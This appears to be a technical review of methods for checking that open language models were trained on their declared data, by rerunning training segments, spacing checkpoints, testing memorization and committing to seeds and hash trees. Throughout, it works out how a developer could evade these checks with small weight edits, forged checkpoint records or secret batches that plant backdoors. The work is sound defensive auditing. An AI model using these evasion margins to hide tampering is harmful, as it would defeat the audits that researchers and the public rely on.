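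The author also compared a late version of pythia-2.8b-deduped with the original v0 models at four checkpoints. The late version was closer to the standard v0 model each time, with cosine similarities of 0.994, 0.500, 0.330 and 0.456, against 0.993, 0.476, 0.307 and 0.418 for the deduplicated v0 model. The author called this signal extremely noisy. At step 64,000, the two v0 models were closer to each other than either was to the late version.

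The post concludes that the evidence for the standard Pile is "convincing but not conclusive". That is fair for the reruns alone, but the order-correlation test makes the case much stronger. The comparison between two datasets worked because any error common to both sets of reruns largely cancelled out. Someone checking for a hidden edit has no second dataset to compare with and has to judge the distance itself. In these reruns, a hidden edit that moved the weights by 1 could have gone unnoticed.

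### Getting the same batches on other hardware

Anyone who retrains a large model will probably use fewer GPUs than the developer did, so the data loader, which supplies the training data, should produce the same batches on any number of machines. *Data Loader Design* describes how Levanter, the training library used by the open project Marin, tries to do this.

The loader first turns the documents into tokens and stores them in a cache. Several processes tokenize in parallel and may finish in any order, but a single writer stores the results in a fixed order, taking a set number of documents from each shard (a group of files) in turn. A document's position in the cache depends on that number and on the list of shards, so anyone checking the data order has to get both right or download the finished cache.

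Levanter then shuffles the passages with a function that turns any place in the shuffled order directly into a position in the cache, so it doesn't need to shuffle and store a long list of positions. A toy version for ten passages is $\pi(i)=(7i+3) \bmod 10$, which sends places 0, 1, 2 and 3 to passages 3, 0, 7 and 4, and uses every passage exactly once. The passage in place 8 is $\pi(8)=9$, which can be calculated without working out the first eight.

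Mixing several datasets makes this harder. If the program picked the source of each passage at random, the number of code passages used before step 50,000 would depend on every earlier pick, and a checker would have to repeat them all. Levanter fixes the number of passages from each source in every batch. If source $k$ supplies $n_k$ passages per batch, then passage $j$ from that source at step $t$ is, in outline:

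$$\text{passage}=\pi_k(n_k\,t+j)$$

With 300 code passages per batch, step 50,000 starts at position 15,000,000 in the shuffled code data. The loader can go directly to that position on any number of machines, as long as the settings are the same. The data can also be shuffled one stretch at a time, so that training can start before the cache is complete.

This design removes one of the uncertainties in the Pythia rerun, but it does not remove rounding. Levanter's developers promise identical results only when the code, data and hardware are the same. One stated goal of the design is to keep batches the same when the number of machines changes, but the document does not report a rerun that tested this.

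### Restarting without the optimizer state

A checker who starts from a checkpoint after step 0 without its optimizer state can start Adam with empty averages, but the first steps will be too large, as in the example with one weight.

When Adam's averages start at zero, it enlarges them to compensate. After $k$ steps it divides the average of the gradients by $1-\beta_1^k$ and the average of their squares by $1-\beta_2^k$. On the first step, Adam therefore divides each weight's gradient by its own size, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate $\eta$. Steps are normally smaller because a weight's recent gradients often have opposite signs and partly cancel in the average.

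The difference is easy to estimate when the gradients are mostly noise, meaning that they vary around zero from one batch to the next. If their typical size is steady, the typical move on step $k$ after a restart is approximately:

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1^k}{1-\beta_1^k}}$$

With the common choice $\beta_1=0.9$, this step size is $\eta$ on the first step, $0.45\eta$ on the fifth, $0.33\eta$ on the tenth and $0.26\eta$ on the twentieth, compared with a normal value of $0.23\eta$. The first step after a restart is therefore more than four times the usual size, and the step size is nearly back to normal after about 20 steps.

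The first step after a restart can introduce a large error. If all $N$ weights move by $\eta$, the model moves a distance of $\eta\sqrt{N}$. For 2.8 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.0001, that distance is about 5.3, compared with about 1.2 for a normal step. The best Pythia rerun missed by 2.36 in total. Later steps may reduce or increase the error, so a checker cannot assume it will disappear. An edit of the same size would be hard to distinguish from this error.

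The effect on the second average can last longer. With $\beta_2=0.95$, gradients from before the restart make up less than 1% of the average after 90 steps. With $\beta_2=0.999$, another common value, they would still make up 37% after 1,000 steps, so a rerun of a 1,000-step segment would use a different average throughout. The difference matters little unless the gradients have recently grown or shrunk.

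A checker who knows the data order can approximate the missing averages by loading the checkpoint, keeping its weights fixed, and computing gradients on the batches that came just before it, updating only the averages. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, about 100 batches are enough, which adds roughly a tenth to the compute needed to rerun 1,000 steps. The averages will not be exact, because the original run computed each gradient with slightly earlier weights, but using them should prevent most of the oversized first steps.

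Besides the optimizer state, Pythia Paths lists the learning-rate scheduler, the data loader's position and the random-number generator as missing. Researchers can recover the scheduler's state and the loader's position from published settings and a known data order. The random-number state matters only if the program draws random numbers during training, for example to switch off some of the model's units at each step. Where a stored state exists, as it does for Olmicro and for many files in Pythia's GPT-NeoX repositories, using it is better than rebuilding it.

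### What it takes to rerun a larger model

Computing power limits how many people can rerun training. The computation needed to rerun a segment grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. *K2-V2* reports 70 billion weights and 9.8 million tokens per step, compared with 2.8 billion and 2.1 million for the Pythia model, so rerunning 1,000 steps takes about 117 times as much computation for K2-V2 as for the Pythia model. K2-V2 also needs more memory. At four bytes per number, its weights and Adam's two averages take up 840 gigabytes, while the eight A100s in the Pythia rerun have 640 gigabytes in total. A checker would need more GPUs or have to keep part of the state outside GPU memory, which slows training.

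Small models are much easier to rerun, and with Olmicro's optimizer states a rerun can start partway through training. By Ai2's estimate of pretraining time, repeating 1% of the run on one machine with eight GPUs would take about 15 minutes for the 275-million-weight model and about 27 hours for the 2.7-billion-weight model. A university group could repeat the same stretch of the smallest model's run dozens of times in a day and measure how much honest reruns differ from one another before judging a rerun's distance from a published checkpoint.

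## How checkpoint spacing limits the room for a hidden edit

A checker measures how much honest reruns differ from one another, then decides how large a mismatch to accept. A dishonest developer can alter a checkpoint by roughly that much without failing the check. Closely spaced checkpoints should leave less room for a hidden edit, because a rerun over fewer steps drifts less from the published weights and the checker can accept a smaller mismatch. The reduction depends on how fast the drift grows with the number of steps.

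### The acceptance rule

Choi and colleagues scale the mismatch by how far the segment moved the weights, since an error of 5 means little if training moved them by 1,000 and a lot if it moved them by 10. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the published checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, and $\hat W_i$ the weights that the checker gets by retraining from $W_{i-1}$. The normalized error is:

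$$e_i=\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

The numerator is the rerun error, and the denominator is the average distance that the rerun and the published run moved from the starting checkpoint. The checker accepts the segment if $e_i$ is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If both runs moved the weights by 100 and ended 5 apart, $e_i$ is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.08, the checker would accept a published checkpoint up to about 8 away from the rerun.

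Now suppose the honest rerun error is $h$, the largest distance the checker accepts is $\tau$, and someone shifts the published checkpoint by $d$ in a direction unrelated to the rounding errors. The mismatch becomes $\sqrt{h^2+d^2}$, so the edit passes if:

$$d<\sqrt{\tau^2-h^2}$$

With $h=5$ and $\tau=8$, any such edit smaller than about 6.2 passes. Some room always remains because the tolerance has to exceed $h$. Repeated reruns of a large model may all miss by nearly the same distance, because each miss combines many small errors. Even if a checker could rely on this and set $\tau$ at $1.01h$, an edit of $0.14h$ would still pass. At $\tau=1.4h$, the room is about as large as $h$. The calculations below assume a tolerance of about that size.

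Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) used a much wider margin in *SciCheck*. Their checker trained a reference model, reran segments of that training, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error. They tested this on networks with at most about 500,000 weights. For their image classifier, whose operations do not repeat exactly on a GPU, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. In one test, a cheating run computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps and still passed, because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

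A tolerance can also be loose because the checker has a different purpose. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was designed to settle disputes over who trained a model, so its tolerance could fall anywhere between the honest error and the distance between two independently trained models. That is enough to expose someone who never trained the model, but it leaves a lot of room for an edit.

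### How the error grows with the number of steps

Jia and colleagues also measured the honest error for the shortest and longest possible reruns. They trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, reran it with the same starting weights and batches, and expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.001 for a single step and 0.955 for the whole run, which ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations lowered the whole-run error to 0.569, but they slowed the training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. Rerunning one pass through the data (390 steps) at a time gave a smaller error than those settings did, without changing the training.

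The best series of measurements for a language model comes from *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, which, as a control, retrained the 70-million-weight Pythia model separately on the right data, the deduplicated Pile, and on the wrong data, the standard Pile. Pythia's early checkpoints allowed comparisons at several points in the first 1,000 steps.

| Step | Distance, right data | Distance, wrong data | Extra distance from the wrong data |
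|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | None visible |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7% |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 | 30% |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 | 7% |

On the right data, the error grew much faster than the number of steps. If it follows a power law, so that a rerun of $t$ steps misses by an amount proportional to $t^p$, two measurements are enough to find the exponent:

$$p=\frac{\ln(E_2/E_1)}{\ln(t_2/t_1)}$$

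The exponent is 1.62 between steps 32 and 128, 1.65 between 128 and 512, and 1.63 between 512 and 1,000. With the exponent nearly constant, doubling the length of the rerun roughly triples the error.

The distances in the two columns are similar. At step 1,000, a checker who set the tolerance just 10% above the honest error would accept a model trained on the wrong dataset. The same margin would reject it at step 128, which is some evidence that shorter reruns are better at detecting the wrong dataset, although the two runs had not yet separated much at steps 8 and 32.

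The normalized error depends on how far the weights moved from step 0, which the post does not give. The post's distances and cosine similarities imply that the weight vector had a length of about 240 at step 128 and about 309 at step 1,000. If its length was also about 240 at step 0, and training moved it roughly at right angles to the starting weights, it had moved about 195 by step 1,000, and the normalized error there was about 0.6. Two runs that moved equally far in unrelated directions would have a normalized error of about 1.4.

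These errors are large partly because the author used different hardware from EleutherAI's and may not have reproduced the original batches. Choi and colleagues ran both the honest and the dishonest training themselves and got a much clearer separation. They trained GPT-2 models with undisclosed text in one 1,000-step segment, either 50% extra from the same source or 5% extra computer code. Reruns on the disclosed data ended noticeably farther from the altered checkpoints than honest reruns did from one another. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, reruns could detect undisclosed text amounting to a thirty-second of the segment's data, or about 31 steps' worth. An outsider who can match the developer's setup that closely can run a far stricter test than the distances in the table suggest.

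### What denser checkpoints would gain

Suppose a developer publishes enough extra checkpoints to split each segment into $m$ equal parts. If the error grows as $t^p$, the room in each new segment falls by a factor of $m^p$. There are $m$ times as many segments, so the total room falls by a factor of only $m^{p-1}$.

With the exponent of 1.63 from the Pythia control, saving checkpoints every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 would cut the room per segment by a factor of about 43, from 113 to 2.7. The ten shorter segments that replace each original one would have a combined room of about 27, roughly a quarter of the original. To use all of it, a developer would have to alter every segment and push the weights in the same direction each time.

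The factor of 43 comes from one unbroken rerun of one small model from step 0. The checker in this argument restarts at each published checkpoint, which resets the error to zero. The post does not report how far a rerun from step 900 would have drifted by step 1,000.

The learning rate is a bigger problem, because the first 1,000 steps probably fall within Pythia's warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero. A user reported that the checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 were identical in every Pythia model, which is consistent with this. During warm-up, each step moves the weights farther than the one before, so a rounding error in a later step changes them more. If the learning rate rises linearly and the errors of different steps point in unrelated directions, the total error grows as $t^{1.5}$. If they all point the same way, it grows as $t^2$. The measured exponent, 1.63, lies between the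 two, so warm-up alone could explain it, even if early errors did not make later ones worse.

Once the learning rate levels off, the same two kinds of error would grow as $t^{0.5}$ and $t$. The table shows the effect of saving checkpoints ten times as often in that case.

| Exponent $p$ | Room per segment | Room summed over all segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.63 | 43 times smaller | 4.3 times smaller |
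| 1 | 10 times smaller | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times smaller | 3.2 times larger |

The whole-run figures from Jia and colleagues correspond to an average exponent of about 0.6. This understates the early growth in a rerun, because the error levels off as it approaches the distance between unrelated models. The figures also come from image classifiers, which may behave differently from language models. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that the 1.63 holds for the rest of a training run.

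Denser checkpoints cannot leave the checker worse off, even in the last row of the table. Someone with a checkpoint every 100 steps can ignore nine out of ten and rerun 1,000 steps at once, so the limit from 1,000-step spacing still applies to the combined edit. The extra checkpoints add a stricter limit on the edit within each 100-step interval.

Olmicro would allow a better measurement because it comes with optimizer states. A checker could start in the middle of pretraining, rerun the same 1,000 steps several times, save the weights after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and compare the reruns with one another. The experiment would take less than a day with the smallest model.

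### Choosing which segments to rerun

Rerunning every segment takes as much compute as training the model, so most checkers will have to choose which segments to rerun. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes reruns as a tool for a public body that would license training data and verify that developers had used nothing else. It describes the choice of segments as a trade-off between compute and the chance of catching a false record, and notes that no method of choosing segments yet had a formal guarantee.

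A Pythia run has 143 segments of 1,000 steps. If one of them contains an edit larger than the tolerance, a checker who reruns 10 at random finds it with a probability of 10/143, or 7%. To reach 95%, the checker would have to rerun 136. Random checks work much better against widespread changes. If 14 segments contain such edits, 10 reruns find at least one of them 66% of the time. More generally, when a share $s$ of the segments is altered and the checker draws $k$ of them, the chance that all the altered ones escape is at most:

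$$(1-s)^k$$

Nguyen and colleagues tested this bound on runs in which a tenth of the steps were invented, with 10 draws per run. Under the bound, at most 35% of such runs should pass, and 31% to 49% did. The 49% figure, for the image classifier, came almost entirely from unlucky draws in a sample of 45 runs. The researchers estimate that a developer who tampers with only one segment, for instance to plant a backdoor, has a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught, depending on the length of the run.

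A checker who can rerun 10,000 steps covers 7% of the run, whether in 10 segments of 1,000 steps or 100 segments of 100. An edit made at a single moment lies in one segment, so closer checkpoints do not raise the chance of rerunning it above 7%. They do help if the developer needed a long stretch of secret training. If that training took 1,000 consecutive steps and altered ten of the 1,430 short segments, drawing 100 segments would find at least one of the ten 52% of the time, provided that each alteration exceeds the stricter tolerance.

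A checker can also rerun the most suspicious segments first. Jia and colleagues choose those in which the weights moved farthest, because someone who fakes a training record with little computation tends to leave large jumps in it. This rule is close to useless against a small edit, because the altered segment would look ordinary. Choi and colleagues saw a spike in the distance between checkpoints at the altered segment in their experiments with undisclosed text, but they warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape, since nothing would prompt anyone to rerun them.

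Public releases have an advantage over private inspections because many people can share the work. If 20 groups each reran 10 Pythia segments chosen at random, there would be a 77% chance that at least one group drew the altered segment. Fifteen groups could cover the entire run if they divided the segments among themselves.

### The cost of storing more checkpoints

A checkpoint of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model takes 24 gigabytes for the weights and 96 for the optimizer state. Saving one every 1,000 steps takes about 17 terabytes over the run, and saving one every 100 steps takes about 172. K2-V2, a larger model with a longer run, would need about 875 terabytes at the wider spacing and nearly 9 petabytes at the closer one. Shavit counts storage and the time that training pauses while the machines save among the main overheads of this kind of verification, and expects developers to accept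 an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

Optimizer states take up most of the space, so a developer could publish weights every 100 steps and optimizer states every 1,000. For the Pythia model, that would take about 48 terabytes instead of 172. A checker would load the weights and optimizer state from step 50,000, train to step 50,100, and compare the resulting weights with the published ones. The checker would then switch to the published weights, keep the optimizer state from the rerun, which should be almost the same as the original, and train to step 50,200. Errors in the weights would then build up over only 100 steps at a time. The method should work as long as the rerun optimizer state stays accurate, which a checker could test against the published one at step 51,000.

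Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by having the developer record a hash of each group of checkpoints, wait for a random draw, and then delete every checkpoint that was not drawn. This suits a one-time inspection, but it would defeat the purpose of a public release, where someone may want to examine any segment years later.

The developer can also create extra checkpoints on request. Choi and colleagues suggest that the checker name a segment of training and the developer retrain it, saving more often, so that the checker has to rerun only a small piece. But unless the developer's hardware repeats calculations exactly, the second run will drift from the first, as with Ai2's extra early checkpoints for OLMo 2. The new series will then end near the published checkpoint without matching it exactly, and the difference could hide an edit.

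### What a distance cannot measure

The distance between two sets of weights doesn't measure the direction of the difference. Rounding errors scatter across all the weights more or less at random, while someone who edits a model chooses the change for its effect. An unedited checkpoint and one with a backdoor can therefore be equally far from the rerun.

A checker can reduce the honest mismatch from $h$ to about $0.71h$ at best by averaging many reruns of the same segment. The reruns' rounding errors largely cancel, but those in the published checkpoint remain because it comes from a single run.

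A checker who has rerun many segments can subtract the rerun weights from the published weights for each segment and add up the differences. If honest differences have size $h$ and point in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of segments, reaching about $12h$ over all 143. An edit of size $d$ in the same direction every time adds up to $143d$, which would match the honest total if $d$ were only a twelfth of $h$, far too small for a test on a single segment to detect. The method fails if the checker's hardware introduces its own consistent error, and a full set of reruns takes as much compute as the original training. It would at least make it harder for a developer to spread a large edit thinly over the whole run.

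Many training steps can also fit within a small distance. When gradients are mostly noise, Adam typically moves each weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate per step. For 70 million weights and a learning rate of 0.0001, the whole model moves about 0.19 per step. If the room for a hidden edit is 113, the rerun error at step 1,000, it is enough for at least 590 secret steps, and more if the steps do not all point the same way. If the room is 2.7, it is enough for at least 14. Those 14 steps could be enough to plant a backdoor, since a few data points may be enough according to the work that Donaghy and colleagues cite.

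Choi and colleagues think that small changes to the weights could insert a backdoor, but they did not test how small a harmful edit can be, so their results do not establish a safe tolerance. Denser checkpoints make the attacker's task harder by an unknown amount, and at some spacing the remaining room may be too small for a useful edit. Finding that spacing would require experiments that plant backdoors under a strict limit on how far the weights can move.

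Later training might also erase an early edit, which would make the early segments less important. The memorization results give some support for this, since Lesci and colleagues could no longer detect memorization of many pieces of ordinary text by the end of a pass through the data. But a backdoor may not fade as fast as memorized text, and an attacker can repeat the poisoned examples. A developer who controls the run can also test the finished model and, if the backdoor is gone, return to an earlier checkpoint and plant it again.

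After an edit, the weights do not return to where they would have been. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, two models that differed only in rounding ended with different weaknesses to adversarial prompts, so even a tiny early change can have lasting effects. This hinders an attacker more than it helps, because an early change has more time to turn into something unintended, while one made near the end of the run stays close to what the attacker designed.

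### The last segment

An attacker therefore has good reason to alter the final stretch of training, because no later training weakens the edit and most people download the final checkpoint. The loss tests are also weakest in this segment.

For these reasons, a checker should always rerun the last segment and choose only the others at random. For Pythia, this means repeating 0.7% of the original training, and it raises the chance that the check covers an edit in that segment from 7% to 100%. The low learning rate probably helps too, because it makes Adam's steps smaller, which should also reduce the rounding errors they produce. Jia and colleagues found that the learning rate made little difference to the error unless the rate was very high, but they tested an image classifier over 12 steps.

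Developers could also save checkpoints more often at the end of training. A checkpoint every 10 steps over the last 1,000 would take about 12 terabytes for the 12-billion-weight model, optimizer states included, compared with 172 terabytes for a checkpoint every 100 steps throughout. If the error grew with an exponent of 1.63, the room for a hidden edit in each 10-step segment would be about 1,800 times smaller than in a 1,000-step segment. With an exponent of 0.5 it would be only 10 times smaller, but the end of training would still be the best place to use the storage.

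The check has to cover the file that people use. Chan and colleagues describe a developer who passes every rerun, trains the model a little further on other data, and deploys the result. They suggest comparing hashes of the deployed weights and the last verified checkpoint. Anyone can do this for a model that people can download. If the developer offers the model only through a website, outsiders have to compare the probabilities it gives to unusual inputs with those from the verified weights, which requires access to both sets of probabilities.

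To rerun Pythia's last segment, a checker also needs the optimizer state from step 142,000. The one EleutherAI offers on its project page is from the final step, so it is useful only for continuing the training.

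## Forged training records and commitments made in advance

Rerunning the training exposes edited weights because the published batches do not lead to them. But the developer writes the list of batches, so a dishonest one could make the weights some other way and then invent checkpoints or a data order that seem to lead to them. The developer could spend months on this after training ends. The best defence is to make the developer commit to parts of the record before the final weights exist.

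### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning so that a company could show it trained a model that somebody else claims, or check that outside machines did the training it paid for. During the run, the trainer records checkpoints at regular intervals, numbers that identify the passages in each batch, hashes of those passages, and the training settings. A thief who has only the final weights lacks this record, and Jia and colleagues argue that constructing a plausible one from the weights takes at least as much computation as training does.

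The trainer encrypts the training record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date, for example in a public ledger, where nobody can change old entries unnoticed. A thief who copies the record later cannot claim to have published it first.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Developers normally draw these at random from a known distribution, so the verifier runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each layer to measure how far its weights depart from the claimed distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record, and the chances of passing multiply, so two linked honest records that each pass 95% of the time both pass about 90% of the time. Apertus 1.5 would need two records because it continued from the finished Apertus 1.0. The verifier then reruns the training segments in which the weights changed most and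 compares the results with the published checkpoints.

The scheme also works with private data, because the trainer publishes only the hashes of the passages and hands over the text of the segments that the verifier chooses to rerun. If the verifier reruns a newly chosen tenth of each pass through the data, it will have seen $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the dataset after ten passes. Most language models go through their data about once, so the verifier would see only about a tenth of it.

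Choi and colleagues report that several later groups forged records that passed the original checks. Even if those checks had held, they would not be enough against a dishonest developer, because Jia and colleagues aimed only to make forging as expensive as honest training. That deters a thief who wants to save money, but Shavit points out that a developer who wants to hide something may be willing to pay double. Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker does not know the trainer's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. The developer does know them, and in a fully open release so does everyone else. Anyone could copy such a record, and only its date would show who had it first.

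### Four simulated forgeries

Choi and colleagues set the harder task of showing exactly which data produced the weights, even if the developer has more computing power than the original run used. They do not claim their tests are provably secure. They tried the tests on forgeries they made themselves, mostly with the 124-million-weight GPT-2 described earlier. Its 18 checkpoints divide the 18,000-step run into segments of about 490 million tokens each.

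One forgery joined two runs. After the ninth checkpoint, the record switched to checkpoints from a different run, which could have trained on anything before the join. The verifier sees the distance between neighbouring checkpoints jump at the join. The fault in Pythia's standard 2.8B repository, where steps 54,000 to 64,000 hold the final weights, should produce a similar jump without any forgery. The memorization test also reveals the join, but a verifier who checks only the latest segment could miss it. A model from an honest run still shows slight memorization of earlier segments, whereas in the forged record this memorization stopped abruptly at the join. Checking earlier segments requires computing losses at more checkpoints, and Choi and colleagues leave this work out of their estimate that the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as training.

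An attacker can hide the jump by filling the gap with interpolated checkpoints, which are weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side. Choi and colleagues trained the model up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest with blends of that checkpoint and the final one. The validation loss looked normal, but the forgery failed the memorization test on a sample of only 1% of the data, because a blended model has not recently trained on the passages listed for its segment. The same thing happened when they replaced checkpoints 67 to 80 of a 1-billion-weight Pythia run with blends. They expect that trying to restore the missing memorization would make the distances between checkpoints larger again, but they did not test this.

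Blends have another weakness. If $A$ and $B$ are the real checkpoints at either end and $a$ is the share of $B$, two successive blends differ by:

$$W_{a_2}-W_{a_1}=(a_2-a_1)(B-A)$$

If forged checkpoints are plain blends of two sets of weights, the changes between successive checkpoints all point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1. Real training does not follow a straight line, so a verifier can detect such blends by subtracting checkpoint files, without running the model on any text.

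Undisclosed extra data are harder to detect because the memorization test cannot cover passages missing from the published list. In the GPT-2 experiments with added text, a 1% sample showed no difference even when the segment contained 50% more text than the developer had declared, so the verifier had to rely on reruns and on the larger distance between checkpoints. Choi and colleagues also added text to the first, middle or last segment of the 70-million-weight Pythia model's training, and report a visible spike in the distance only for the middle one. A verifier who used distances to decide what to rerun might have skipped the last segment.

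Choi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that reruns detect even small additions, but in the published version they claim only that a large addition, or one from a different kind of text, moves the weights noticeably farther.

Omitted data are easier to detect. Choi and colleagues simulated developers who skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's listed passages. The upper limit on skipped data, computed from 1% of the passages, was close to zero for honest segments and consistently higher even when only 5% was missing. With half the passages missing, the memorization deltas formed two peaks, one for the passages used in training and one for the rest. The verifier uses the limit to choose segments for a rerun, because it does not prove that anything is missing. The test of the data order would be much less useful for finding omissions. If 60% of an honest segment's passages score above the median,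 skipping 5% of the passages would lower that share only to about 59.5%.

A developer could also replace some listed passages with secret ones, which keeps the number of steps and the distance normal. The omission test can detect such a swap unless it is smaller than a few percent.

| Forgery | Distance between checkpoints | Loss on validation text | Memorization of listed passages | Rerun of the segment |
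|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined | Jumps at the join | Not reported | Missing for older segments | Proposed, result not reported |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Jump split into smaller ones | Nothing unusual | Usual pattern missing | Not reported |
| Undisclosed extra data | Larger if the addition is large or unlike the rest | Not reported | No difference | Mismatch |
| Omitted data | Not reported | Not reported | Too many passages look untrained | Mismatch expected, not tested |

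In the complete procedure, the verifier reruns the segments that the low-compute checks flag and some chosen at random, which also show how far an ordinary segment moves the weights. If a rerun differs from the published checkpoint by more than the tolerance, the verifier repeats it several times to see whether the checkpoint is still an outlier. Reruns soon take more compute than the initial checks. Four segments of the GPT-2 run are 22% of its training, while four of Pythia's 143 are 2.8%, so closely spaced checkpoints also reduce the compute this procedure needs.

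Choi and colleagues list other ways to evade these checks besides small additions of data and small changes to the weights. False claims about settings such as the learning rate might disguise a large change, and several forgeries together might defeat tests that detect each one alone. The procedure does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can list the batches beforehand.

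### A seed computed from the data

All the tests above take the starting weights and the data order as given. A forger who could choose either one freely, after the final weights existed, could look for choices that fit. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not prevent this, because many convenient sets of starting weights also look random. Choi and colleagues take the choice away by computing the seed from the dataset:

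$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the passages in the dataset, and $\circ$ means concatenation. The developer picks the 32-bit number $r$, so that several experiments can use the same data with different seeds. Public random-number generators then turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the passages.

Suppose a developer trains on a million passages and later wants to claim that one of them was different. The new passage has a different hash, which changes the seed, the starting weights and the position of almost every passage. The memorization test would show that the real checkpoints match the newly calculated order no better than a random one. The developer can still try different values of $r$, but there are only about 4.3 billion of them, and even 1,000 passages can be arranged in more than $10^{2567}$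 orders, so finding two similar orders by trial and error is practically impossible.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that searching for starting weights that lead to a particular set of final weights is also hopeless. If two units in a hidden layer swap places along with all their connections, the model's output stays the same. A layer of ten units therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and real layers have far more. Training from random weights is equally likely to end in any of them, so it will almost never end near the chosen one. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave for others to establish. The argument fails for the simplest linear models, where every starting point leads to the same solution.

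The scheme requires at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, because the memorization test can only show which segment between checkpoints a passage was trained in. Every release with regular checkpoints easily meets this requirement. A developer who trains in stages, as Ai2 does, can compute a new seed for each stage's dataset. The last passages in the calculated order can also serve as a validation set, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's choice of one. The scheme does not prevent a developer from mixing secret batches in with the listed ones.

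Ai2's seeds for the second stage of OLMo 2 include 42, 666 and 42069. Someone who had searched billions of seeds for a convenient one would be unlikely to end up with those, so they are mild evidence of honesty. But they don't depend on the data, so they don't tie the run to a particular dataset. A developer who calculates a seed from the data also has to specify the random-number generator exactly, because the same seed can produce different numbers on processors from different makers.

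### Hash trees

Berghoff proposed in 2020 that developers seal the whole record with a hash tree. The developer hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the codes together in groups until a single code, the root, remains. If the groups are pairs, the code above $a$ and $b$ is $H(a\,|\,b)$, where $a\,|\,b$ means $a$ followed by $b$. A Pythia run has 143,000 batches, so its tree would have 18 levels above the batches. To prove that a batch belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the batch and at most 18 other codes, which take up at most 576 bytes. The verifier uses these to compute the codes up the tree from the batch and checks that the last one equals the root.

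Berghoff's tree covers the model's architecture, the settings and seeds, and a hash of every training item. For each checkpoint, it covers the step number, the weights, the items used before the next checkpoint, and anything else needed to resume training, such as Adam's averages. The developer signs the root. When a verifier later picks a segment, the developer hands over that segment's checkpoints and data, and the verifier checks them against the root before rerunning the segment. The developer can keep everything else private because its hashes reveal nothing about the data.

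Once the root of the tree is public, the developer cannot find out which segments the verifier has chosen and then repair them before handing them over. The tree does not make the verifier more likely to pick a false segment, however. In Berghoff's example, a verifier who reruns 50 of 2,500 segments misses all five false ones about 90% of the time.

Berghoff divides each checkpoint into small groups of weights and hashes each group. In his example, the resulting hash tree is about half as large as the weights. A verifier who reruns a segment needs the complete checkpoint anyway, so one hash per file would be enough. At 32 bytes each, hashes for a Pythia model's 154 checkpoints would take about 5 kilobytes. If a run repeats exactly on any hardware, as the one in *OPEN-1B* does, a developer could publish a hash for every step. A verifier could then find the exact step where a rerun first differed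 from the original without downloading the checkpoints in between. The hashes for the 80,957 steps in *OPEN-1B* would take 2.6 megabytes.

### Why the date matters

A root hash published after training prevents later changes to the record, but the developer may already have altered the record to fit the weights. Suppose a developer edits the final weights in the tenth week of a run. If nothing is public yet, the developer can also alter the earlier checkpoints so that the change builds up gradually and no segment looks unusual. If the developer posted each checkpoint's hash as the run saved it, the checkpoints from the first nine weeks are fixed, and the whole edit falls in the last stretch, which a careful checker would rerun anyway.

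Posting hashes early would also hinder a developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint to replant a backdoor, because the new checkpoints would not match the posted hashes. Honest developers also go back after a hardware failure or a jump in the loss, so they would need to announce each restart and keep the abandoned checkpoints so that others can check the reason.

Shavit proposes that the developer commit to the training settings and the batches at the start by having the chips log a hash of them. In his scheme, which he designed for governments, the chips also copy the weights from their memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. His calculations assume that each chip makes a copy every ten days on average. The developer later has to present a training record that includes those weights. It could not have tailored the list of batches to them, because it committed to the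 list before the weights existed.

Shavit also points out that the developer has to commit without knowing which tests the verifier will use. Verifiers can keep some methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and can apply methods invented after the developer commits. For example, EleutherAI released the retrained Pythia suite in 2023, and anyone forging its records then would have had to pass the order-correlation test that Kuditipudi and colleagues published in 2025.

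Early commitments do not expose a developer who lies from the start. They can train on secret text and post correct hashes of the resulting checkpoints beside a list of batches that omits that text. Only a rerun would reveal the mismatch. A developer could also post several series of hashes under different names and later acknowledge only the convenient one, so the series has to appear in one announced place.

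A dated hash shows that a file existed by that date, but not how long it had existed. A developer could therefore finish the run in private, alter the record, and then post the hashes week by week as if training were still under way.

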